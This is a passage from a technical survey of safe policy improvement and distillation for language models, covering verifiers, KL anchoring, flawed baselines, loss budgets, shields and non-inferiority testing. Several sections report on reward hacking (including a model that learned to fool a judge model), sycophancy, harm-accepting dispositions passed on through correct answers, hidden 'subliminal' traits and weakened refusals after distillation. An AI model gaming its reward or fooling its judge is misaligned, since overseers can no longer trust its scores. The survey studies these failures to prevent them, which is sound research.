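Supervised training made both models much more robust, but the mathematics model stopped benefiting from useful plans. This is unsurprising, since ignoring all plans works well when every plan in training is bad. Reinforcement learning restored the benefit but lost half of the robustness. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points and the smaller differences mean little. The results were steadier on WebShop, a simulated shopping task.

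Wang and colleagues did not train on a mix of useful and misleading plans, though that would be the natural way to teach a model to tell them apart.

The training partly carried over to other kinds of information. When four copies of the mathematics model worked together, the version with supervised training corrected 11 wrong answers after seeing its peers' work and changed one right answer to a wrong one, while the original corrected two and spoiled two. However, the model with supervised training still scored lower with corrupted notes (14.4%) than with no notes (28.9%).

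### What each method tests

The methods differ most in the question they put to the verifier:

| Method | What it tests | Decides for each | Extra cost | What the theory covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPD | Whether the teacher's action helps the student | Token | No extra attempts | Every update, if exact |
| TGOPD | Whether the teacher usually solves the prompt | Prompt | Three teacher attempts | Nothing about reward |
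| DiffGate | Whether the student failed | Solution | No extra attempts | Size of the signal |
| Advantage-Guided Gate | Whether the model succeeds after a step | Reasoning step | Many completions in training, 20 candidates per step in use | A perfect gate; a learned one up to unknown constants |
| Training on misleading plans | Whether the model succeeds despite the plan | Solution | A separate training run | Nothing |

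AOPD and the Advantage-Guided Gate both estimate whether the teacher's guidance helps a student that has to finish the solution by itself, which is the right thing to measure. AOPD's estimate is very noisy but takes almost no extra computation, while the gate's is better but needs many completions. *Verify Before You Distill* describes an intermediate method, SPOT, which tries a few of the teacher's suggested tokens and has the student finish the solution from each one. TGOPD uses a coarser test, but it only has to check three whole solutions, which is easy, and it doesn't need to estimate any token's value.

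No theorem here covers a real training run from start to finish. A developer can still guarantee the end result by testing the final student against the starting model on fresh prompts, whichever method trained it. Suppose each model attempts every prompt once. By Hoeffding's inequality, a measured gain of five percentage points on about 2,400 prompts rules out a loss in expected reward with 95% confidence. If the measured gain is zero, ruling out a loss of more than two points takes about 15,000 prompts. The prompts must be a fair sample of those that matter, and the confidence level holds only if the developer tests a single candidate.

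## When the baseline is itself flawed

A student can pass a strict test against its baseline and still perform poorly. Safe policy improvement only limits how far the student's expected return may fall below the baseline's, J(π_b). With no slack, the same 95% confidence guarantee means a score of at least 0.90 if the baseline scores 0.90, but only at least 0.20 if the baseline scores 0.20. More data can reduce the slack and the failure probability, but it can't raise the baseline's own score.

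The rules behind the guarantees can also make a bad baseline harder to leave, because they allow a change only if the baseline's data support it or if the baseline can carry on successfully afterwards.

### Actions the baseline never tries

Suppose a baseline always uses column multiplication and succeeds 40% of the time, but would succeed 90% of the time if it split the product. The record contains no attempts at splitting, so SPIBB keeps the probability of splitting at the baseline's zero. If the developer deploys the resulting policy to collect a larger record, that record won't contain splitting either, and SPIBB will keep choosing column multiplication however often this is repeated.

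If the baseline splits the product 1% of the time and the threshold is 50 attempts, the record needs about 5,000 visits to that state for a roughly even chance of containing 50 attempts, and about 6,200 for a 95% chance. If only one solution in twenty reaches the state, 5,000 visits require 100,000 solutions. SPIBB keeps the action at 1% until the threshold is met, so attempts don't accumulate any faster in new records.

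Mistakes that an expert makes often are much easier to fix than mistakes it always makes. The "careless expert" in Sharma and colleagues' gridworld tries the alternatives 10% of the time in its bad states, so 500 visits to those states include about 50 such attempts. On Atari games, their method also learned good policies from 100,000 recorded steps by an expert that took the worst action half the time.

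### Advice the baseline cannot follow up

In the two-route problem, the student earns 0.46 and the teacher 0.95. The student succeeds on the hard route only 10% of the time, so that route's advantage is 0.10 − 0.46 = −0.36, and a safe rule rejects it.

There is a good case for this. A student that switched to the hard route today would solve 10% of problems instead of 46%. The teacher's score shows that the route works for the teacher, but a smaller model may never learn to finish it. The route helps only once the student succeeds on it more than half the time, and a developer who has to release the student after the next update can't count on reaching that rate by then.

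A safe rule may keep the student from ever getting the practice it needs. Suppose luck decides whether the easy route succeeds, so training can't raise its success rate above 50%. Once the student is on the hard route, the rule still accepts the teacher's advice there, where the correct next step has an advantage of +0.90. The student therefore gets better at the hard route while taking it less often, and the outcome depends on which happens faster.

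We can follow this race with AOPD, using exact advantages and a step of 0.1. Without AOPD's cap on importance ratios, the hard route disappears at the fifth update, when the student succeeds on it about a third of the time, and the student's score then stays at 0.50. With the cap, the route's share falls more slowly, from 10% to about 4.5%. By the eleventh update, the student succeeds on the route more than half the time, and the advantage turns positive. The student then starts to take the route more often, and its expected reward never falls at any point in the run.

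So a rejection doesn't have to be permanent if the student keeps trying the route occasionally. But this calculation improves every state equally at each update. In real training, a route that appears in 4.5% of attempts provides few examples to learn from, and noisy estimates could easily eliminate it first.

### Confident mistakes

Discarding the teacher's negative margins protects a student that knows better than its teacher, but it also protects a student that is confidently wrong.

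Suppose the student puts 90% on a wrong token and 5% each on the right token and another wrong one. The teacher puts 90% on the right token and 5% on each wrong one. The table shows the effect of one idealised natural-gradient step of size 0.1, and how many such steps it takes for the right token to become the most likely.

| Signal | Confident error | Right token | Other token | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
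| Before training | 90.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | |
| Two-sided margin | 85.2% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 7 |
| Positive margin, magnitude weight | 88.5% | 6.6% | 4.9% | 21 |
| Positive margin, on/off weight | 89.5% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 29 |

The two-sided signal works faster because it directly lowers the probability of the wrong token. With a one-sided signal, that probability falls only as the right token's probability rises.

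These are average updates. In practice, Zhao and colleagues apply OPOD's one-sided signal only to tokens the student wrote. If each solution has a 5% chance of containing the right token, the chance that none of eight solutions contains it is 0.95⁸, or 66%. In those cases the one-sided signal is zero for every sample, whereas the two-sided signal still makes the error less likely.

If the student almost never writes the right token, even the two-sided signal isn't enough. Suppose the student gives 90% probability to one wrong token, nearly all of the remaining 10% to another wrong token, and one in 100,000 to the right token. Pushing the first wrong token down to 10% raises the second to about 90%, but raises the right one to only about one in 11,000. To fix this, the teacher has to supply its probabilities for tokens the student didn't write, or write a correct continuation itself.

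OPOD also rewards reasoning that makes the correct answer more likely under the teacher, which can separate better from worse attempts even when all of them fail. But it penalises divergence from the student's starting policy, and in this example that penalty pulls the error back towards 90%.

### The wrong baseline

Sometimes the developer is mistaken about which policy produced the data. Suppose the record comes from the student that splits the product 60% of the time, but the developer thinks it comes from an older checkpoint that chose evenly between splitting and column multiplication. The developer wants to evaluate a revised student that splits 80% of the time. The importance ratios should be 1.33 and 0.5, but the developer calculates 1.6 and 0.4. The estimated success rate is then

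$$0.6\times1.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.4\times0.4\approx0.93$$

The true rate is 0.80, and more data from the same source won't correct the estimate. One warning sign is that the ratios average 1.12 over the record, when they should average 1. A change in sampling temperature alone can cause this kind of mismatch.

If the developer estimates the baseline from the record instead, the loss depends on the estimator. In the helicopter task, Simão and colleagues tried both a neural network and a simple estimate based on similar recorded states. With 3,000 recorded steps, the simple estimate scored 1.22, while the true baseline scored 2.27. SPIBB beat the true baseline in 51.4% of runs with the simple estimate, and slightly more often with the neural network. In small random environments, though, estimated baselines worked slightly better on average than the true one. In Sharma and colleagues' gridworld,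 SPIBB's worst runs got worse when it had to estimate the baseline.

A developer may also know exactly which model is the baseline and still choose a bad one. This happens when a model that has lost some ability becomes the reference for the next round of training. The student is then compared with the weakened model, so it can pass without recovering the lost ability.

### Anchoring to a flawed reference

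With a KL penalty of strength β for drifting from a reference model, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by a factor that depends only on the reward. If the reference agrees with a user's false claim 99% of the time, and the reward multiplies the odds of a correction by ten, the trained model still agrees 91% of the time. If two answers earn the same reward, their relative odds don't change.

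*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tests what this means for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly. A tiny two-layer transformer was trained on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that, for each problem, accepted the correct answer and one fixed wrong answer. In the starting model, about 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. The formula predicts that this share stays the same at any penalty strength, since the verifier rewards both kinds of answer equally.

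When each wrong answer was acceptable on only one problem, training without the KL penalty cut the share to about 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97.8%. Because all problems shared the same parameters, the rejection of an answer on the other problems made it less likely everywhere. A strong KL penalty preserved the flaw, bringing the share back to its starting level and lowering accuracy to 82.1%.

By contrast, an anchor to the starting model would have helped when the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems. In that case, training with GRPO increased by 66 percentage points the share of rewarded answers that were wrong. As Li and colleagues conclude, anchoring is useful only when the reference's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach.

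A reference can also be flawed because it has lost good behaviours. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) argues that distilled models tend to drop rare behaviours, and that anchoring a student to them keeps it from recovering those behaviours. Suppose a good answer gets a reward of 1, any other answer gets 0, and β is 0.1. If the reference gives the good answer a probability of 1%, the best anchored policy gives it 99.6%. If distillation has cut that probability to one in a million, the best anchored policy gives it only 2.2%. The student is also unlikely to write such a rare answer during training, so it may never receive the reward.

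Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, has a related weakness because its training signal weakens as the student improves relative to the reference. Suppose the reference is 1,000 times as likely to give the worse answer as the better one, and β is 0.5. By the time the student has reduced this ratio to 10, the signal has lost more than four fifths of its initial strength, although the student is still more likely to give the worse answer.

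In experiments on simple mixtures of distributions, Cha and Cho got higher rewards by training a broad model on preferences first and distilling it afterwards. They found the same with small SmolLM2 language models, but that experiment is weaker evidence. The broader reference had 360 million parameters and the distilled one 135 million, so size changed along with coverage. The experiment also didn't test the recovery of rare behaviour, because the target was a model trained on text sampled at low temperature, which favours common behaviour.

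*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a constraint that forbids a trained model from being more sycophantic, or more prone to agree with a user's mistaken belief, than its starting model. The paper proves that if ordinary training would increase sycophancy, the policy closest to the ordinarily trained one that satisfies the constraint is exactly as sycophantic as the starting model. For example, if the starting model agrees with a false claim 40% of the time and ordinary training would raise this to 60%, the constrained model still agrees 40% of the time.

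The problem they address is common. For each of many prompts containing a false belief, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than before training. They didn't test the constraint in training.

None of these experiments varied the strength of the anchor on a large language model with a known flaw. The formula and the toy experiment are strong evidence that anchoring can preserve a flaw, but they don't show how much of the flaw survives in a large model after ordinary training, which may stop far from the theoretical optimum.

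### A better reference

The most direct remedy is to repair the starting model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) removed reward-hacking examples from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before reinforcement learning began. Hacking stayed near zero throughout the run, and the true reward reached about 0.78. When the developer can't check the data in advance, the paper recommends penalising hacks as they occur. Larger penalties reduced hacking on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training task, from 38% to 15%.

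Another option is to replace the reference during training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, regularly reset it to the current student. The table shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers:

| Student and task | Fixed reference | Regular resets |
|---|---|---|
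| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, summaries | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets helped a lot on most of the summarisation tests but not on the instruction tests in the table. They also keep the model less close to the original. If each round reaches its optimum, i rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty of β/i, so after twenty rounds the effective penalty is β/20. Ackermann and colleagues found that lowering β alone didn't match the results of resetting. They attribute the difference to changes in how training proceeds.

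The timing of a reset matters. In one of their experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty learned to fool a language-model judge, and its true accuracy on school mathematics fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. If a developer had reset the reference at that point, later training would have protected a model that solved almost none of the problems. A developer who uses resets should also keep testing against the original model.

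*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes a more flexible constraint. The reference model makes small corrections to the student's outputs, so the constraint tightens when the outputs get worse and relaxes when they improve. The students earned higher rewards on dialogue and programming tasks, and training stayed stable. But a reference model that shares the student's flaw probably won't correct it.

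ARMOR accepts any policy as the reference, but an unfamiliar one has a cost. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a second bound, on the shortfall below any other policy that the data do cover, and it gets worse if the data cover the reference poorly. It is proportional to

$$\left(\sqrt{C(\pi^\dagger)}+\sqrt{C(\pi_{\text{ref}})}\right)\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

where π† is the other policy, n is the amount of data, and C is larger for policies that the data cover badly. If C is 1 for both policies, replacing the reference with one for which C is 100 means that the same bound takes about thirty times as much data. So an unfamiliar reference is a good choice if the developer has other evidence that it performs well, and a risky one otherwise.

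### A budget for temporary losses

If every update has to be at least as good as the baseline, the student can't pass through a temporary dip. *Conservative exploration* sets a limit on total losses instead. A common version requires that, after any number of rounds t,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}J(\pi_i)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,t\,J(\pi_b)$$

where α is the fraction of the baseline's total reward that the learner may give up. Rounds that beat the baseline add to the budget, and the learner can spend the surplus later.

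This addresses the lack of data on untried actions. With α = 5% and no negative rewards, a learner can explore in one attempt out of twenty, follow the baseline in the rest, and stay within budget even if every exploratory attempt fails. With the baseline that never splits the product, the learner would collect 50 attempts at splitting in 1,000 visits. If 45 succeed, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true success rate above 72% with 95% confidence, compared with 40% for column multiplication.

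A 5% budget is also enough for the two-route problem. Suppose the student mixes in four more percentage points of the teacher's policy with each update. It gets past the dip after eight updates, and its accumulated loss never exceeds 3.3% of what the baseline would have earned. By the twelfth update, its total reward is higher than the baseline's would have been.

During a dip in performance, the learner can't predict whether it will recover. A sensible precaution is to set a deadline and restore the saved baseline if the learner hasn't recovered by then.

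Even this may be too strict for a language model trained in private. If the baseline keeps serving users during training, bad practice answers waste only computing time, so the developer can allow a large temporary loss and apply the strict test to the finished model. Loss budgets matter more when the learner serves real users during training or its actions then have other real consequences.

### Following the teacher for longer

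The student rejected the hard route because the test assumed that it would have to continue alone after one step. A longer test lets the teacher write the first k steps before the student takes over. In the two-route problem, the results are:

| Steps written by the teacher | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Choice of route | 14% |
| Choice of route and everything after | 95% |

The one-step test measures only the fall to 14%. A developer could test handovers at several points in a real solution, with a few hundred attempts at each, to find out how much of the teacher's method the student needs to learn before it can finish on its own.

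The 95% is still the teacher's success rate, so it shows only what the student could gain. A safer way to use the result is to start some training attempts partway along the hard route. The student then practises the part it finds difficult without choosing the route more often elsewhere. Once it succeeds there more than half the time, the route also passes the ordinary one-step test.

This takes more computation than a one-step test, and it fails if the student is too small to learn the continuation. It also relies on a teacher that can finish the problem, because long stretches from a weak teacher would give the student more bad text to learn from.

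### Absolute standards

A guarantee relative to the baseline can't establish that a model is good enough, so the developer needs a separate minimum. If the baseline is at 0.20, the developer could set the floor in Thomas and colleagues' test at 0.80 and also require no loss on any skill the baseline has.

The same applies to harmful behaviour. Shapira and colleagues enforce their relative limit by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the example where training would raise agreement with a false claim from 40% to 60%, the penalty is about 0.81, on a scale where one unit of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e (about 2.7). A fixed ceiling of 5% would instead require a penalty of about 3.35. The larger penalty will move the student further from ordinary training, and the method needs a reliable detector of agreement.

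*IR³* (2026) combines the two kinds of standard to repair models that already exploit their reward. A KL term keeps the repaired model close to the original. One version of the method also sets a fixed ceiling on estimated hacking. The penalty on hacking increases automatically when the estimate exceeds the ceiling and relaxes once it falls back below. Without the ceiling, the KL term would keep pulling the model back towards the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

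An absolute standard also requires enough test cases. To show with 95% confidence that a model agrees with false claims less than 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 representative prompts with no failures. Allowing one failure raises the number to about 475.

Keeping the baseline always satisfies a relative standard, but it may violate an absolute one. If the baseline agrees with false claims 40% of the time, the limit is 5%, and no trained student meets that limit, the developer has no acceptable model to release. The rule then has to specify an alternative, such as restricting the model to tasks where it meets the standard, or passing the remaining cases to a person.

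## What a guarantee on measured reward leaves out

Relative and absolute standards share a limitation: they apply only to behaviour that the developer scores. Expected return depends on a reward r and a distribution of prompts D,

$$J_{r,D}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

and each guarantee holds for one choice of both. If r checks arithmetic answers and D contains only arithmetic problems, a student could go from refusing every request for help with a crime to refusing none, and J would stay the same. More data and a smaller slack would not reveal the change.

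### Weaker refusals after harmless training

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled a small Gemma model from a larger one on harmless instructions. They then measured how closely the small model's answers matched reference texts and how often it complied with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety test.

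| Training | Match with reference texts | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 16.0% |
| Distillation, chat format | 30.2 | 51.4% |
| Distillation, plain text | 23.6 | 19.2% |
| Fine-tuning without a teacher, chat format | 30.1 | 53.2% |

The chat format adds markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Fine-tuning without a teacher did as much damage as distillation, so the training data and format probably caused the damage, rather than bad guidance from the teacher. Training on plain text avoided most of the damage but also lost most of the benefit. On the same safety test, a Llama student and a Qwen student got worse by only four or five points.

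Even distillation intended to improve safety can reduce it. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that student models became less safe after distillation meant to help them resist jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's refusals) in several languages.

### Correct answers from different teachers

A teacher can also pass on its dispositions through answers that a verifier would accept. To test this, in *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to accept risks to people and the other to avoid them. These two versions and the original then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. They kept only correct answers, used the same questions for every teacher, and trained three smaller models on those answers, one from the Qwen family and two from others.

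The results for Qwen2.5-7B include ManagerBench, in which a model must choose between its assigned goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people:

| Teacher | Held-out science questions | Avoids harm on ManagerBench | Complies on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 36.5% | 35.3% | 34.1% |
| Original | 54.8% | 45.6% | 48.9% |
| Harm-accepting | 57.9% | 31.0% | 42.0% |
| Harm-avoiding | 56.0% | 58.7% | 40.7% |

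All three students would satisfy a guarantee based on the science questions, but the one with the highest score is the most willing to put people at risk. Over three training runs, the gap in harm avoidance between the last two students ranged from 19 to 28 points. The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers, and one student showed almost no difference between them. Compliance on SORRY-Bench didn't always rise either, and with the original Qwen teacher it fell in the other two students.

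On-policy distillation gave a similar result, although the student generated all the text and the teacher only scored it. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios after training with the harm-accepting teacher and in 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found a much larger effect with teachers that had learned to give harmful answers. Their student, Llama-3.1-8B, started from the same model as the teacher and trained on harmless prompts. On-policy distillation raised its share of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 67.2%. When the prompts were mathematics problems, the share still rose to 24.5%. Removing the student's misaligned answers before each update, which discarded 15% to 20% of the samples, didn't prevent the transfer.

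### Traits hidden in numbers

The strangest case is *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

1. Tell a teacher model in its instructions that it loves cats.
2. Have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else.
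3. Train a copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instructions.
4. Ask the copy for its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat", although its training data contain only numbers.

Nief and colleagues considered this a fragile side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model's weights. The add-on's *rank* sets its capacity. Using one learning rate for every rank, they found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none with full fine-tuning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found the strongest transfer at the lowest rank. With about 26,000 lists, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. These are worst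 cases, taken at the learning rate that produced the most transfer in each setting.

Keeping the student close to its starting model doesn't reliably prevent this. In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues hid a preference for owls in the choice of preference pairs and trained students with DPO. Strengthening the implicit KL penalty from 0.04 to 0.16 increased the transfer. They suggest that such constraints favour simple changes to the model, and that learning a general preference for owls is a simpler change than memorising the data.

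A developer can also miss the trait by testing under the wrong conditions. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

### A verifier that accepts wrong answers

If the score is wrong, a guarantee can certify a decline as an improvement. Suppose a verifier for 17 × 23 checks only whether the answer ends in 1. A student that drops a carry in column multiplication may write 371 instead of 391 and still pass. Suppose also that column multiplication fails only in this way, and that every failed attempt at splitting ends in some other digit.

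| Policy | True success rate | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (60% splitting, 40% column) | 70% | 94% |
| Always split | 90% | 90% |
| Always use column multiplication | 40% | 100% |

The verifier reverses the correct ranking of the three policies. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,700 attempts by each model would be enough to certify the last policy as better than the baseline with 95% confidence, and more attempts would only raise the confidence. Rules that weight a teacher's advice by its advantage would fail too, because column multiplication now has a measured advantage of +0.06 instead of −0.30.

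Verifier errors don't always reverse a comparison. Let p be the true success rate, f the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and g the share of right answers that it rejects. The measured score is

$$p(1-g)+(1-p)f$$

Suppose the verifier accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction g of correct ones. If f and g are the same for both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − f − g, so it has the right sign as long as f + g is below 1. In the example, f differs between the models, because the verifier accepts 80% of the baseline's wrong answers and all of the last policy's.

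Training tends to create such differences, because it rewards whichever wrong answers pass. An error rate measured on the starting model can be badly out of date by the end of training. A developer should use a more reliable method to check random samples of accepted answers from both the *final* student and the baseline.

### Learning only from rejections

Many cheap checks are reliable in one direction only. A program that fails a valid unit test is wrong, but one that passes may still contain a bug. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this for Qwen3-4B before training:

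| Check | Test set | Accepted answers that are wrong | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public unit tests | CodeContests | 21% | 91% |
| Public unit tests | TACO | 65% | 88% |
| Format and rule checks | ZebraLogic | 73% | 35% |
| The model looks for its own errors | OlympiadBench | 46% | 13% |

Every answer that the unit tests and rule checks rejected was wrong, as were about 96% of those the model rejected when it checked its own answers. But passing the self-check was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. These figures imply that about 46% of the answers that passed were wrong, compared with about 49% of all answers before the check.

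NOPO lowers the probability of rejected answers and never directly rewards accepted ones. This is nearly the opposite of OPOD's one-sided clipping, which keeps only the teacher's positive signals. NOPO multiplies each update by the student's pass rate on that prompt. If no attempt passed, it makes no update, because the rejections don't indicate what the student should do instead.

The share of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once depended on the number of attempts:

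| Attempts | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

The model trained with GRPO was much better than the starting model for a user who wants one answer, even though training rewarded some wrong programs. With 512 attempts, it solved fewer problems than the starting model. Either model could therefore count as better, depending on which score the guarantee uses. Xu and colleagues don't prove that NOPO improves expected reward under either score.

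### Good behaviour from a wrong reward

Wrong rewards sometimes do surprisingly little harm. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained ATAC, the relative-pessimism algorithm, on recordings of a simulated hopping robot. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the same rewards with the sign reversed. The resulting policies often did much better than the policy that had collected the data, and a few beat policies trained on the true rewards. Similar effects appeared with other algorithms, including CQL, on dozens of datasets.

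They attribute this to pessimism, which makes the learner prefer actions that keep it in situations the data covers. In many datasets, recording stops when something goes wrong. In one example, an agent in a grid has to reach a key without touching lava, and any episode that touches lava ends early. Only agents that reach the key can stay in recorded states indefinitely. A pessimistic learner therefore reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards, while plain imitation of the data failed.

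The theorem requires three conditions:

- The record covers every state and action that the best policy would use.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough to avoid leaving the record, now or later.
- The data have a *positive bias*. Among policies that stay within the record, any that scores nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward must also be close to the best policy on the true one.

A record of solutions to 17 × 23 has this bias if someone has deleted every solution with a dropped carry. If those solutions remain, pessimism does not protect against the last-digit verifier, because column multiplication is well covered and its measured score is perfect. More varied data can make the problem worse by giving the learner more ways to pursue a wrong reward. Li and colleagues also warn that the bias can be harmful, in which case even the right reward may produce the wrong behaviour.

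The good benchmark results for ATAC and CQL may be partly due to how the data were collected. Li and colleagues recommend also training on wrong rewards to see how much the true reward contributes.

The theorem also shows that if every recorded state is safe, the learned policy is unlikely to reach an unsafe one, whatever the reward. To rely on this, a developer has to know that the recorded states are all safe, which for a language model means recognising unsafe text before training starts.

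### Testing each protected behaviour

The most direct remedy is to list the behaviours that must not get worse and test each one separately. Such tests would have revealed the 12-point drop on ChartQA under ordinary distillation, which was not visible in the average.

The right check for a decline is a *non-inferiority test*, which the new model passes only if the data rule out a decline of more than a chosen margin Δ. An ordinary significance test can easily miss a real decline when the sample is small. In Tang and Yen's results, the student of the harm-accepting teacher complied with 20.5% of the requests in HarmBench, another safety test, up from 12.5% before training, but the difference was not statistically significant.

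If both models answer the same prompts, the number of prompts required is roughly

$$n=(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\frac{\psi}{\Delta^2}$$

where ψ is the share of prompts on which only one of the two models behaves acceptably. For a 5% chance of passing a student that is worse by the full margin, z_α is 1.64. For an 80% chance of passing one that hasn't changed on average, z_β is 0.84. With ψ = 10% and a margin of one percentage point, the test needs about 6,200 prompts. The same number gives an ordinary one-sided test an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point drop. With 440 prompts, the size of SORRY-Bench, the smallest practical margin is about 3.7 points.

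Suppose there are twenty protected behaviours and the developer releases the student only if it passes every test. The 5% level needs no correction for the number of tests, because a student that is a full point worse on refusals must still pass the refusal test, which happens at most 5% of the time. But if the results were independent, an unchanged student with an 80% chance of passing each test would pass all twenty only about 1% of the time. It would need about a 99% chance on each test to pass all twenty 80% of the time.

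The developer needs a correction to say *which* behaviours are protected even when some tests fail. The simplest, *Bonferroni*, divides the 5% by the number of tests, using the same union bound as for repeated updates. *Holm's method* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It controls the same error as Bonferroni and rejects at least as often. Tang and Yen used Holm's method to compare their students.

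| Requirement, with a one-point margin and ψ = 10% | Prompts per behaviour |
|---|---|
| One behaviour, 80% chance of passing | 6,200 |
| Twenty behaviours, 80% chance of passing all | 15,800 |
| Twenty separate claims with Bonferroni, 80% chance of passing each | 13,300 |
| Twenty separate claims with Bonferroni, 80% chance of passing all | 26,400 |

The developer must know in advance which behaviours matter, how to score them, and in which prompts and settings they will occur. A fondness for wolves, for example, would go unmeasured because nobody would have thought to include it.

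Other methods are meant to control hidden traits during training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) limits how far the student moves along an internal direction associated with a trait. The limit suppressed transfer of the trait and preserved task performance, but someone has to choose which trait to monitor. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for finding such traits without naming them first, and the method did well on seven new tasks. If it also works for traits that the researchers didn't plant, it would fill an important gap in testing.

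### Removing unsafe actions first

WSAC, from the section on pessimism, penalises policies for added safety costs. A *shield* instead removes actions that look too dangerous before the learner starts improving its policy. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine this with SPIBB:

1. Estimate from the record a range for the probability of every possible transition, so that all the true values lie in their ranges with probability at least 1 − δ.
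2. For each action, calculate the worst-case chance of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target state, if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.
3. Remove actions for which this chance is at least θ.
4. Divide the baseline's probability for the removed actions equally among those that remain.
5. Run SPIBB from this shielded baseline.

For a problem with 64 states, four actions and three outcomes per action, step 1 would require about 480 visits to each state-action pair to estimate every probability to within ten percentage points, with δ = 0.1.

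The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield permits leaves a route whose risk is at most θ, but not that the learned policy takes that route. Suppose each of ten steps offers a tempting action with a 19% risk of disaster, and a risk-free route is always available afterwards. With θ = 0.2, the shield permits all ten risky actions, and a policy that takes them all has an 88% chance of disaster.

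The improvement guarantee is also now relative to the shielded baseline, which can score lower than the original. Suppose a baseline uses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.78. If the shield removes the second action, step 4 splits its probability equally between the other two, which lowers the average to 0.66. A developer who wants to protect the original score has to test for that separately.

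Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems, with 1,000 runs for each setting. Shielding generally helped most with small datasets and in the worst 1% of runs. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst runs with a shield were better than the average run without one. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal.

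The developer has to know which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible. Every state must also have at least one sufficiently safe action. If a state has none, the algorithm permits the actions closest to the threshold, and the guarantee no longer holds. These requirements are realistic for an agent with a short list of tools, where deleting a database, for example, is clearly unsafe. They are much harder to meet for free text, because almost every partial answer is a new state and the harm may depend on what the reader does with the answer.
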